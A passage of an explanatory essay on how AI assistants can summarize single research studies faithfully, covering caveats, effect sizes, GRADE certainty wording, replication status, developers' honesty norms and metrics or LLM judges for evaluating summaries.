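If an assistant adds a caveat to every finding, the caveats no longer help users tell strong findings from weak ones. Suppose it hedges 90% of weak findings and 10% of strong ones. A hedge is then nine times as likely on a weak finding as on a strong one, so it tells the user a lot. If the assistant hedges 90% of both, a hedge tells the user nothing about a finding's strength. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues observed something close to this, a habit of calling nearly every forecast "somewhat certain".

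The evidence here doesn't show whether users start to ignore caveats that appear everywhere. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that people often accept wrong answers even though the major AI products warn that they can make mistakes. This is consistent with users ignoring the warnings, but it doesn't show how they would behave without them. The experiments described above can't answer the question either, because people saw only a few answers in a single session. A better test would follow users for weeks, showing some a caveat on every finding and others a caveat only on weak ones.

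Caveats also make answers longer, though some add only a few words. In the first unemployment experiment, the range took five words, while the vague statement, which reduced trust more, took 18. The experiments provide little evidence on whether a long list of limitations would obscure the main result or make people stop reading, because their texts contained at most a few short expressions of uncertainty.

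There is better evidence that caveats can make people doubt sound information. The vague statement lowered trust in fairly precise official figures, and a hedge made conclusions from leading journals seem slightly less credible. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain parts of an AI's answers made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but also more likely to reject correct ones. But the first-person hedges in *I'm Not Sure, But…* improved accuracy overall, so doubt can do more good than harm when many answers are wrong.

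The balance of true and false findings that users reject depends on which findings get a caveat. Suppose an assistant reports 100 findings, half of them true, and a caveat makes a user reject one finding in five regardless of whether it is true. If every finding has a caveat, the user rejects 10 true findings and 10 false ones. If only the 40 weakest have caveats, and 10 of those are true, the user rejects two true findings and six false ones. To hedge this selectively, the assistant has to judge the strength of evidence well, which models have so far done unreliably.

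## What should a summary say about effect size, sample size and replication?

No published standard appears to cover how an AI assistant should summarize a single study. The closest guidance comes from medicine, where researchers have set out what a trial abstract should contain and how to word the conclusions of a systematic review. Adapted to a single study, this guidance suggests that a summary should cover who took part, how large the effect was, how large or small the true effect could be, the main weakness of the design, and whether anyone has replicated the finding. The conclusion should be no stronger than these facts allow.

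### Who took part, and how many

The EQUATOR Network, which promotes complete reporting of health research, lists in *1b. Structured Abstract* what the abstract of a randomized trial should contain, including who could take part, how many people the researchers assigned to each group and how many they analysed. The last two numbers can differ. If 60 students had started the app study and 20 had dropped out, calling it "a study of 40 students" would hide a serious problem, because the students who gave up may be the ones the app didn't help. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance behind the standard checklist for trials, cites a review of trials in four leading medical journals, in which the typical trial lacked data on the main outcome for about 9% of participants.

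A summary should also name the kind of participant. A 70-year-old user who reads that the participants were students can see that the result may not apply to someone that age, and would have more reason for doubt if the participants were mice. The experiments in the previous section suggest that many readers don't know what a small sample implies, so the summary should follow the sample size with a short explanation, such as "too few to tell a small benefit from a large one".

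### The effect in units a reader can use

A writer could describe the app study's result as a significant improvement, a d of 0.70, a gain of 7 points or a score 14% higher. "Significant" doesn't give the size, and d means little to most people. The 14% depends on where the scale starts. If the test gave everyone 50 extra points, the averages would be 107 and 100, and the same gain would be 7%. A gain of 7 points is accurate, but only someone who knows the test can judge how large it is.

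One solution is to convert d into the chance that a randomly chosen app user outscores a randomly chosen student from the comparison group. If scores in both groups follow a normal curve with the same spread, this chance is

P = Φ(d / √2).

The √2 appears because the comparison involves two people, whose scores both vary. The gap between their scores has an average of 7 points and a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 points, and 7/14.1 is 0.495. The share of the normal curve below 0.495 is 69%. The ends of the confidence interval, 0.08 and 1.32, convert to 52% and 82%. Researchers sometimes report trials this way. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* includes a trial on fingernail injuries where the probability of a better-looking nail with one treatment was 0.55, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.60.

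A summary that uses this figure has to mention that 50% would mean no difference. Otherwise a reader could mistake 69% for the probability that the app works or the share of users it helps.

For outcomes that either happen or don't, such as a fracture, a summary should give both the absolute and the relative effect. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, give the example of a treatment that reduces hip fractures by 16%. It prevents about 3 fractures per 1,000 people if 20 of them would otherwise have one, and 32 if 200 would. Doctors and laypeople tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative figure. But the absolute figure applies less well to other groups, because it depends on how common the outcome is among them.

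The simplest way to give both is to report the counts in each group. Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes (2022), in *Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary*, include a summary in which 10 of every 100 people might quit smoking with nicotine e-cigarettes, compared with 6 of every 100 using nicotine-replacement therapy or nicotine-free e-cigarettes.

### What the two ends of the interval would mean

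Pitcher and colleagues tell writers to leave confidence intervals out of plain-language summaries. They seem to object to notation such as "95% CI 0.61 to 1.05", which an assistant can easily avoid, rather than to ranges themselves. One of their own examples gives a range, saying that a change to IVF treatment raises the chance of a live birth from 33% to between 37% and 44%.

A range is more useful if the reader knows which effects would matter. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compare the interval with the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would consider important. Suppose people would want a gain of at least 2 points in return for four weeks of training. The interval for the app study runs from 0.8 to 13.2 points, so the benefit could be too small to matter or more than six times the minimum. If a study with 200 students per group had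 found the same 7-point gain, the interval would run from 5 to 9, and even the smallest benefit in that range would be worthwhile.

Cochrane Kidney and Transplant (2017), which advises people who write reviews on kidney disease, has model wording for a promising estimate with a wide confidence interval. It first states that the treatment may improve the outcome, then adds a sentence beginning with "However" to explain that the treatment might also make little or no difference, or make things worse. An assistant can use this wording for a single study too, as long as it doesn't write that the true effect has a 95% chance of lying in the confidence interval.

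### The design and its main weakness

Pitcher and colleagues advise leaving out the study design unless there is a specific reason to include it. There usually is a reason when summarizing a single study, because the design determines which verb is accurate. If researchers randomly assigned students to the app, a summary can say, with suitable caution, that the app "raised" scores. If students chose the app themselves, the summary can say only that app users "had higher" scores, because people who choose memory training may differ from those who don't.

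The summary should then name the most serious bias and the direction in which it would push the result. In the app study, app users may have tried harder on the test, which would make the app look better than it is. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reports that, where blinding was possible, unblinded trials have usually found larger effects than blinded ones, although some investigations found no such pattern. Blinding matters most for subjective outcomes such as pain and very little for deaths, so the caveat "the study was not blinded" is worth including only for some studies.

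A summary should also mention if a trial was stopped early. Researchers sometimes stop a trial because the interim results look very good, but the results may look that good partly by chance. In a review of 143 such trials, the typical trial stopped after 66 events, such as deaths or heart attacks, and the trials with the fewest events reported the largest effects.

### How to word replication status

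The checklist for abstracts doesn't include replication, because authors write the abstract before anyone can repeat the study. Cochrane's rules on searching are a better model for reporting replication. Pitcher and colleagues ask for the month and year of the search and a plain statement when the search found no studies. The table applies these rules to the app study.

| Replication status | Possible wording |
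|---|---|
| Succeeded | A later study of 400 students also found a benefit, but a smaller one (2.5 points instead of 7). |
| Failed | A later study of 800 students found no benefit and makes a gain of more than about 1.4 points unlikely. |
| Failed, but too small to settle the question | A later study of 50 students found no clear benefit, but it was too small to rule one out. |
| Mixed | Two later studies found a benefit and two did not. The largest found a gain of 1 point. |
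| None found | I searched FLoRA and the web in December 2026 and found no attempt to repeat this study. |
| Not searched | I have not checked whether anyone has repeated this study. |

The wording gives the new effect and sample size because whether a finding "replicated" or "failed to replicate" depends so much on the definition. An assistant that relied on memory should use the last row, even if it is fairly sure that no replication exists.

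### Matching the conclusion to the evidence

Santesso and colleagues developed standard sentences for the GRADE system that combine an effect's size with the certainty of the evidence. The table shows the main wording for an outcome that a treatment might increase.

| Certainty | Large effect | Moderate effect | Small but important effect | Trivial or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | results in a large increase | increases | increases slightly | results in little to no difference |
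| Moderate | probably results in a large increase | probably increases | probably increases slightly | probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | may result in a large increase | may increase | may increase slightly | may result in little to no difference |
| Very low | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain |

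Writers can use "likely" instead of "probably", and "the evidence suggests" instead of "may". When certainty is very low, they can either leave out the direction of the effect or state it with "may" and add "but the evidence is very uncertain".

The scale makes the choice of words consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that readers will understand them. Santesso and colleagues asked 110 people whether the sentences were acceptable, not what they took them to mean. Most were specialists in review methods, and only 13% described themselves as readers of reviews. Some respondents pointed out that "may" can also mean "may not". In one example, 57% rejected "suggests" for low-certainty evidence, but the researchers kept it despite having planned to revise any statement that more than 40% found unacceptable. Pitcher and colleagues add that "probably" has no single translation in Chinese and that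 French has at least three ways to translate "may". A summary should therefore give the numbers alongside these words.

Respondents also found "we are uncertain" less clear than "the evidence is uncertain". The difference matters more for an assistant, because "I am uncertain" could mean that the model doubts its own reading of the paper.

A summary should put the qualifier in the same sentence as the result. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting systematic reviews, recommends stating the certainty of the evidence wherever results appear, including in the abstract and conclusions.

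### Where GRADE doesn't fit a single study

GRADE rates all the evidence on one outcome. That evidence can be a single study, but only a literature search can show that there are no others. An assistant that has read one uploaded paper can use GRADE's word "may" to describe the finding, but it shouldn't give a GRADE rating as if it had reviewed the literature.

If a search finds only the app study, an assistant could rate the certainty of its evidence as Guyatt and colleagues recommend. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high certainty. The interval excludes zero, so the rating for whether there is any benefit would normally not be lowered for imprecision. But Guyatt and colleagues warn that large effects are unusual in trials and that attempts to replicate early ones often fail, so they also consider the sample size. Their rule of thumb for an outcome such as a test score is 400 people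 per group. The app study has 5% of that, which justifies lowering the rating by two levels, to low. The risk that app users simply tried harder could lower it further, to very low.

Another careful reader might stop at a rating of low. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a page of questions and answers about the method, advises that a rating should reflect an expert's considered overall judgement, and that one that seems too high is probably the result of a mistake. This advice is reasonable for experienced reviewers but risky for a language model, which could settle on a conclusion and then find a rating to match.

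The size column causes a different problem. Santesso and colleagues choose the size word from the point estimate alone, because the certainty rating already takes the width of the interval into account. But when a small study finds a significant result, the point estimate is probably inflated. A gain of 7 points is more than three times the smallest worthwhile gain, so it might count as a large effect, and the template would then give "may result in a large increase". A reader can tell from "may" that the large effect might not exist, but not that the true effect is probably smaller. The 2025 wording mostly avoids this, because Guyatt and colleagues write only that a treatment "may have a benefit" or "may have an important benefit". An assistant summarizing one small study should use that wording and give the numbers separately.

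### The app study, rewritten

Suppose that all 40 students took the final test, that the paper doesn't mention side effects or a plan registered in advance, and that a search finds no replication. A misleading headline might be:

> Brain-training app boosts memory by 14%, study finds

The arithmetic is right, but the headline applies the result to everyone, uses a percentage that depends on the scale, and turns a score on one test into "memory". An assistant with room for one sentence could write:

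> In one study of 40 students, those who used the app averaged 7 points more on a memory test than those who did not, but the study was too small to show whether the real benefit is trivial or large.

A paragraph has room for the other elements:

> The only study I found tested the app on 40 students. After four weeks, the 20 who had used it averaged 57 points on a memory test, compared with 50 for the 20 who had not. With that difference, a randomly chosen app user would outscore a randomly chosen non-user about 69% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Because the study was so small, the true gain could be anywhere from negligible (less than 1 point) to large (13 points). The students also knew who had used the app, so app users may have tried harder on the test. I searched FLoRA and the web in December 2026 and found no attempt to repeat the study. The app may improve scores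 on this test, but the evidence is very uncertain, and the study did not measure everyday memory.

An expert would want the statistics and the reasoning behind the rating:

> This randomized, unblinded trial compared four weeks of app training with usual activities in students (20 per group, all analysed). Mean post-test scores were 57 and 50 (SD 10 in each group), a difference of 7.0 points (95% CI 0.8 to 13.2; d = 0.70, 95% CI 0.08 to 1.32; p = 0.027). The probability of superiority is 69% (52% to 82%). An estimate had to be at least d = 0.62 to reach significance, so the effect is probably exaggerated. With a normal prior for true effects (mean 0, SD 0.3), I estimate d = 0.33 (95% range –0.10 to 0.76). This is my own calculation and does not correct for bias. The main risk of bias is greater effort by app users. The paper has no mention of preregistration or harms. I found no replication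 in FLoRA or on the web (December 2026). I rate the certainty as very low, downgraded two levels for imprecision and one for risk of bias.

All three versions describe the same study with the same caution. The longer ones add reasons and figures, but a reader who sees only the one-sentence version should not be more confident than the expert.

### When there is room for only one caveat

Pitcher and colleagues warn that some people may read only the key messages of a summary. An assistant with room for one caveat should choose the one that would most change the reader's conclusion. A retraction for faulty data or a much larger study with a different answer comes first, because either can overturn the finding. A mismatch with the user's question, such as a result from mice when the user asked about people, usually comes next.

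If none of these applies, the assistant can compare how far each weakness might move the estimate. For the app study, allowing for exaggeration lowers the estimated gain from 7 points to between 3 and 5, depending on the prior. Extra effort by the app users might account for about 2 points. The lack of a known replication doesn't lower the estimate by itself. The one caveat should therefore be about the small sample, as in the single-sentence version above. If a study with the same design had 4,000 students, the estimate would be precise, and the better caveat would be that app users may have tried harder.

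A caveat about funding could take priority if the app's maker paid for the study and controlled the analysis. But an assistant shouldn't choose a caveat only because it is easy to find. Readers learn nothing about this study from "more research is needed", because that applies to nearly every study.

### When to offer a discounted estimate

A summary that reports 7 points and adds that small studies exaggerate leaves the user to guess how much to subtract. An assistant can do this better than most users, but the result is then its own estimate rather than the paper's finding. It could write:

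> The study reported a gain of 7 points. Small studies with significant results usually overestimate the effect, so my own rough estimate is 3 to 5 points, and the true gain could be zero. Apart from the 7 points, these figures are not in the paper.

A discounted estimate is most useful when the user is making a decision that depends on the size of the effect, such as whether to pay for the app. The assistant also needs a reasonable basis for the discount, such as results from similar programmes or from thousands of medical trials. If it can't explain in a sentence where the discount comes from, it should say only that the true effect is probably smaller.

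In other situations a discounted estimate is unnecessary or unhelpful. Someone who asks what the paper found, perhaps to cite it, needs the published figure. If a large replication or a good meta-analysis exists, the assistant should report that result instead of its own estimate. The main risk of giving a discounted estimate is that users will treat it as more scientific than it is, or repeat it as the study's result. The assistant can reduce that risk by giving the published figure first and the discounted one as a rounded range.

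### A small study that found no significant effect

Suppose the 40 students had gained only 3 points, with an interval from 3 points worse to 9 points better. According to *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17*, it would be a common mistake to conclude that the app does not work.

The usual alternative, "there was no evidence of a difference", is also open to criticism. *Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* argues that a nonsignificant result still favours a difference unless the estimate is exactly zero, because several identical results would together become significant. This is right, but the evidence can be very weak. An observed gain of 3 points is only about 1.6 times as likely if the true gain is 3 points as if the app does nothing, so someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely should now give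 the 3-point gain a probability of about 61%.

The GRADE template also has a drawback here, because it could produce the same sentence for this result as for a significant gain of 7 points. Santesso and colleagues would choose the size word from the estimate of 3 points, so at low certainty the sentence would be "the app may increase memory scores". A sentence based on the range is more informative: "App users scored 3 points higher on average, but the study was too small to tell whether the app helps, harms or does nothing."

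An assistant can report that an effect is absent or too small to matter only if the study supports that claim. Ideally, the study does so with an equivalence test or a Bayesian analysis, as *Can I trust this paper?* recommends.

### A small study contradicted by a larger one

Suppose a second team tests the app on 800 students, half of them in a comparison group, and finds a difference of zero, with an interval from –1.4 to 1.4 points. If both studies are otherwise equally good, the larger one gets 95% of the weight, and the combined estimate is a gain of 0.3 points. "Studies disagree about whether the app works" would be accurate but misleading, because it suggests the evidence is evenly balanced.

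The summary should begin with the larger study:

> The app probably makes little or no difference to memory scores. A study of 800 students found no benefit, and its results make a gain of more than about 1.4 points unlikely. An earlier study reported a gain of 7 points, but it had only 40 students.

Even if the user asked about the earlier study, the assistant should put the larger one near the top. But if the studies differ in more than size, for example because the larger one let students choose whether to use the app or tested a five-minute version of the training, the assistant should explain the difference and be less confident that the earlier result was wrong.

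### A rare disease with only small trials

Suppose 24 patients with a rare disease join the only trial of a new drug. The disease gets worse in 3 of the 12 who take the drug and 9 of the 12 who take a placebo, a difference of 50 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 10 to 73). A trial would need about 200 patients to detect a more typical effect, such as cutting the risk of worsening by a quarter, and that many patients may never be able to take part.

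In a similar case, a reviewer had a single trial with very few events and thought that GRADE rated it too highly. Clarity Research recommends lowering the certainty by two levels because the sample is so small, or by three if the reviewer doubts that there is any effect. A reviewer who suspects that other trials failed and went unpublished can also lower the rating, even if only one trial is available.

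An assistant should not lower its standard for "probably" just because better evidence is hard to obtain, but it should not dismiss the trial because of a low rating. Clarity Research points out that people considering a treatment need the best available estimate and its certainty, however many studies there are. An assistant could write that the drug may slow the disease, give the counts in each group, and explain that the true benefit is probably smaller and that no larger trial exists. A patient might reasonably try the drug on this evidence if they have no other options, but perhaps not if they have a good alternative.

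### A serious harm in a small study

Suppose 2 of 20 people who took a supplement developed liver failure, compared with none of 20 who took a placebo. The difference is far from significant (p = 0.49), but "no significant difference in side effects" would be a dangerous summary. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* notes that trials can't detect differences in rare harms, and this trial had only 40 participants.

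When two of 20 people taking a supplement develop liver failure, information from outside the study matters more than the p-value. If liver failure would normally affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 such people during the trial, the chance of two cases among 20 is less than 2 in a million. That chance would be much higher if the participants already had liver disease. The summary should therefore lead with the counts and mention any other likely cause. It should not claim that the supplement causes liver failure or that one person in ten will be affected. The interval around that 10% runs from about 1% to 32%.

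A summary should treat benefits and harms differently because mistakes about them have different consequences. Someone who waits for better evidence before taking a supplement loses little if it turns out to be safe, but someone who never hears about the two cases of harm could be seriously hurt.

A summary also needs to word the absence of reported harms carefully. If none of 20 users had a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Some papers don't report on harms at all. Among 133 trial reports in leading medical journals, 27% gave no information on severe adverse events. Pitcher and colleagues ask writers to say when a study didn't report unwanted effects. "The abstract does not mention side effects" is much safer than "the supplement had no side effects".

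### A user who wants a yes or no

A user who asks "Does this app work? Just yes or no" still deserves a direct answer, but it doesn't have to be "yes" or "no". The four levels of certainty translate fairly well into "yes", "probably", "maybe" and "nobody knows yet". An assistant can also say "no" or "probably not" when good evidence rules out a worthwhile effect. For the app study, it could answer, "Nobody knows yet. The only study I found was promising, but it had just 40 students." If the larger study of 800 students existed, "probably not" would be fair.

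The assistant also has to notice whether the user is asking if the study found an improvement or if the app works. Only the first question can be answered yes. A plain yes to it can easily sound like a yes to the second, so even the shortest answer should add that the study was small.

Often the user wants to know whether to use the app. Pitcher and colleagues tell Cochrane's writers not to make recommendations, and those writers can't know what each reader values or can afford. An assistant may know this about the user, or it can ask. It could then reply that the evidence is a poor reason to pay $200 for the app, but that trying a free version would take little more than time.

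## By what standard is a summary faithful, and how is that measured?

Suppose the abstract of the app study ends with "Training with the app improves memory." An assistant that repeats this sentence reports the paper's conclusion accurately. The summaries recommended in the previous section are more cautious and add a warning about effort that the paper may not contain. Whether this makes them more or less faithful depends on what a summary should be faithful to.

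### The authors' conclusion or the evidence?

One view is that a summary should convey what the authors concluded, because that is what the user asked for and can check against the paper. The authors also know more than the model about how they ran the study. The user may have no way to tell if the model's appraisal is wrong, and Tayebi Arasteh's test of models' evidence grades gives little reason to trust such appraisals. A model might also judge findings more harshly when they conflict with what it learned in training, which would give users a biased picture of the literature.

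The opposing view is that users ask about a paper mainly because they want to know whether the app works. If the abstract is inflated, an accurate summary of it misleads them too. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) develops this position for research that AI systems help carry out. Li says that evidence "licenses" some claims and not others, and calls the move from a licensed claim to a stronger, unlicensed one "claim drift". A claim has a strength, a boundary (the people or conditions it covers) and a modal status, such as possible or established. Researchers who lack the evidence for a claim can collect more or adjust any of these. For example, "the app improves memory" might become "the app may improve students' scores on this test". Li's argument is conceptual and includes no experiments. It also depends on someone correctly judging what the evidence licenses, which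 models do unreliably.

Grawitch thinks the right standard depends on what the summary is for. He argues that abstracts are short and defensible by design, while in discussion sections authors interpret their results and explain why they might matter. Readers expect some of this from a summary too, so a broader claim can be a reasonable inference. In his view, Peters and Chin-Yee measured "textual fidelity" rather than "epistemic distortion", and their own discussion section also goes beyond the comparisons they made. He tried their three prompts on their paper with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear, though he calls this test anecdotal.

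Purpose matters because citing a study and acting on it call for different information. Scientists often generalize, but that doesn't make their generalizations accurate. Thelwall also found that the main claim was weakest in the discussion section in six of eight journals, which fits poorly with Grawitch's picture of those sections. And an assistant asked to "summarize this" often isn't told the purpose. Purpose can justify changing what a summary includes or puts first, but it doesn't change how well the evidence supports a claim.

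### Reporting the claim and the appraisal separately

An assistant can avoid choosing between the first two standards by reporting both:

> The authors conclude that the app improves memory. They tested it on 40 students, and app users scored 7 points higher on a memory test (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 13.2). In my view, this is too little evidence to tell a trivial benefit from a large one.

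A user can check the first two sentences against the paper, and they remain useful even if the third is wrong. If the assistant had merged everything into "the app may slightly improve memory", the user couldn't tell whether the caution came from the paper or the model.

The middle sentence is important, and even someone who distrusts a model's appraisals can accept it, because copying a sample size and an interval takes little judgement. Li also recommends pairing each supported claim with a stronger "non-claim" that the evidence doesn't support. For the app, the non-claim might be that it improves everyday memory.

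Even with separate reporting, readers may remember only the authors' claim, especially if it comes first, and the model still has to judge which studies are weak. Separate reporting can be brief, though. "The authors conclude that the app improves memory, but they tested only 40 students" fits in one sentence.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, announced a version organized around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. By default, the model should also approach questions objectively. It should not tell people what it thinks they want to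 hear, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). A user who has just paid for the memory app should therefore get the same account of the evidence as a sceptic.

The new Spec also limits how far a model should substitute its own judgement for the user's. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a model should consider how users might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and help them reflect, but should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made. The passage is about users' choices rather than research papers, but applied to summaries, it favours telling the user that the study had 40 participants and letting them decide about the app.

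OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced by the new edition, went into more detail. It defined lying by omission as "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". The app study's sample size is such information, but a model that omits it because it fails to identify it as important isn't withholding it deliberately. Users could override the rule against misleading them only with an explicit instruction, such as a request for the authors' conclusion and nothing else, so "summarize this" would not be enough.

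The 2025 edition also told models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence the user's behaviour, especially when a mistake could have serious consequences. It ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, so a model that hedges every finding does worse on the ones it gets right. It told models to avoid putting numbers on their own uncertainty unless asked, but that is no reason to omit a paper's confidence interval, which describes the study's uncertainty rather than the model's.

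Mowshowitz compared the two editions and considers them similar in philosophy and practice. He criticizes many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A weak study with a confident abstract is a difficult case, since respect for the user's request and honesty about the evidence can conflict. He also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue.

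Publishing a norm doesn't show that models follow it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), published seven months before the revision, presented a suite of tests of how well models follow the Spec. But a general honesty score would show whether a model reports sample sizes only if enough of the test questions asked for summaries of studies.

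### One flawed summary and five kinds of metric

The choice of standard determines what a metric should compare a summary with. To measure fidelity to the authors, researchers can use the paper itself. To measure fidelity to the evidence, they need an outside judgement, such as the Cochrane conclusions in MedEvidence, or a broader set of sources, as in SmoothScore. Consider this summary of the app study:

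> Students who used the app averaged 7 points more on a memory test than those who did not.

Every fact is correct, but the sample size and the confidence interval are missing.

The simplest metrics measure word overlap by counting the words that a summary shares with a reference summary written by an expert. The one-sentence version from the previous section can serve as the reference. Its 40 words include the sample size and a warning about it. All 18 words of the flawed summary appear in it, so precision is 18/18, recall is 18/40 and the F1 score is 0.62. A better summary might use different words: "Twenty students given the training outscored twenty others by about seven marks, though such a tiny trial leaves the true gain very uncertain." It shares only four of its 23 words with the reference, so its F1 score is 0.13.

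A reference summary may also omit the sample size. *Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) collects more than 35,000 short summaries that researchers had written about papers in their reference lists. For one study of milk production in cattle, the abstract mentions that the researchers genotyped seven selected bulls, but the summary doesn't, so a model scored against that summary wouldn't be penalized for leaving the number out.

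Lyu and Ke also compared these human-written summaries with those of five open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. On average, 46% of the words in the human summaries did not appear in the abstract, compared with 33% to 40% for the models. The models' summaries scored as harder to read than the abstracts on standard readability formulas, while the human ones scored as slightly easier. These measures are useful for describing style, but they don't show whether a summary is faithful, since it can be accurate or misleading however many of its words are copied.

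An entailment check uses a model to estimate whether one text follows from another. The flawed summary follows from the paper, so it passes. No check of this kind can detect an omission. A paper that supports both "app users scored higher" and "there were 40 students" still supports the first statement when the summary leaves out the second. "The app improves memory" would also pass, because the abstract contains that conclusion.

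In atomic-fact scoring, a model splits the summary into single facts and checks each one against the paper. The flawed summary has three: the participants were students, the comparison was with students who didn't use the app, and app users scored 7 points higher. The paper supports all three, so precision is 100%. Coverage is the share of facts on a list of essential ones that appear in the summary. Suppose the list also contains the number of students, the interval, the risk that app users tried harder, and the result of a search for replications. The summary then covers three of seven facts, or 43%. Jung and colleagues combined precision and coverage when they tested systems against Cochrane reviews. Coverage falls when a summary omits essential facts, but because it is an average, a summary missing only the sample size and interval would still score 71%.

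**Certainty and exaggeration.** These metrics rate how strongly a text states its claim, or compare an original sentence with a rewritten version. A rater would probably find the flawed summary less certain than "Training with the app improves memory", because it only reports what happened in the study, so the metric would show no exaggeration. Comparing the summary with the evidence instead of the abstract might not help either, since the summary makes no general claim that could be too strong, though a reader may still infer one.

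**Rubrics.** A rubric is a list of questions or scoring rules that a person or a model applies to each summary. If the questions are "Does it give the number of participants?" and "Does it explain how small or large the true effect could be?", the flawed summary fails both. If the only question is "Is the summary accurate?", the same summary will probably pass.

| Metric | Result for the flawed summary | Catches the omission? |
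|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with an expert's summary | 0.62, compared with 0.13 for a better one | No |
| Entailment by the paper | Fully supported | No |
| Atomic facts, precision | 3 of 3 correct | No |
| Atomic facts, coverage | 3 of 7 included | Yes, if both facts are on the list |
| Certainty compared with the abstract | Less certain | No |
| Rubric with specific questions | Fails both questions | Yes |

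The two successful metrics work because someone decided in advance that a summary should contain a sample size and an interval. That decision comes from the evidence standard, or at least from a view about what users need. A specific rubric can also reward a summary that includes the required items but overstates the finding. "The app, tested on 40 students (95% CI 0.8 to 13.2), is proven to boost memory" would pass both questions, so a rubric needs a third one about whether the conclusion is too strong.

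### When a model is the judge

People can grade a few dozen summaries, but researchers who want to grade thousands usually ask a model, called a judge, to apply the rubric. They then compare a sample of its scores with human scores and report how well the two agree. In simulations with five-point scales, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that testing for differences with a judge's raw scores produced too many false positives, even when agreement with human scores was high. For several measures of agreement, the problem was worst at values between 0.80 and 0.90, a range often called "almost perfect", and disappeared only above 0.99.

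If a judge is biased, scoring more consistently makes it more likely to produce a statistically significant false difference between models. Suppose two models summarize the same 100 papers equally well, but one writes more confidently, and the judge gives its summaries an extra 0.2 points on average. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.08, and a test will find a significant difference about 71% of the time, instead of the 5% expected without bias. If noisier scoring raised the standard deviation to 1.6, the judge would agree less with human raters, but the false difference would be significant only 24% of the time.

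The example is realistic, because Arawjo cites evidence that model judges favour confident answers. They also tend to favour longer answers and their own. A judge that favours confidence could reward the overstatement that a test of research summaries is supposed to detect. For yes-or-no scores, higher agreement reduced but did not eliminate false positives in his simulations. That is another reason to ask specific questions, such as whether the summary gives the number of participants.

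Arawjo recommends correcting the judge with a method called prediction-powered inference. People score a random subset of the summaries, and the researchers use the gap between human and model scores to adjust the overall average:

corrected average = λ × J_all + (H_sub – λ × J_sub).

J_all is the judge's average over all summaries, while J_sub and H_sub are the judge's and the people's averages over the subset. The method estimates the weight λ from the data, and it is close to 1 for an accurate judge and close to 0 for a useless one. Suppose a judge gives 200 summaries an average score of 4.1. On a random 40 of them, the judge averages 4.2 and people average 3.7. With λ = 1, the corrected average is 4.1 + (3.7 − 4.2) = 3.6.

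The judge's scores still add information. If their squared correlation with the human scores is 0.4, adding them makes the 40 human ratings as informative as about 59. Arawjo considers the method worthwhile at a squared correlation of 0.4 or higher, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The correction treats human scores as the truth, but Zhou and colleagues found that human raters can also be biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Raters therefore need clear instructions about what to reward.

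### Small evaluations of small studies

Many tests of how models handle weak evidence are themselves small. Yun and colleagues used 30 pairs of abstracts, and Williams used 51 rated summaries. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

Suppose a model includes the sample size in 24 of 30 summaries. A 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 63% to 90%, which is too wide to tell whether the model is mediocre or good at this. I calculated that interval with the Wilson method, which Arawjo recommends for yes-or-no results from small evaluations. The usual textbook formula can fail badly on such small samples. For a model that succeeded 15 times out of 15, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson method gives 80% to 100%.

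Researchers often estimate uncertainty with bootstrap intervals, which they compute by drawing many new samples from the results they already have. Arawjo found that these intervals were too narrow in nearly all of his tests with fewer than 100 items, and he advises against them. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

Choosing the best result creates a winner's curse here too. A developer who tries eight models with five prompts each has 40 combinations and 780 pairs to compare. Even if all 40 were equally good, about 39 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level without a correction. The top score would also probably be too high, so the developer should test that combination again on new papers before relying on it.

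### What a direct test would need

None of the experiments described so far shows whether a model's conclusion becomes weaker when the evidence does. Researchers could test this by writing two versions of a paper that differ only in the strength of the evidence. One version of the app paper would have 40 students, and the other 4,000. With the same averages and spread of scores, the interval would narrow from 0.8–13.2 to 6.4–7.6 points, so the number of students and the interval have to change together. To find out which one affects the model's conclusion, some pairs could report only the number of students and others only the interval. To test the effect of replication, researchers could keep the paper the same and also give the model a search result showing a successful replication, a failed one or none.

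The abstract's confidence needs to vary separately from the strength of the evidence. Otherwise, a model that copies the abstract's tone could appear to have judged the evidence. Yun and colleagues did nearly the reverse of this test by changing how an abstract presented the same trial. Combining two levels of evidence with two levels of confidence gives four versions of each paper. The table shows how strongly three imaginary models might state their conclusions, on a scale from 0 to 10.

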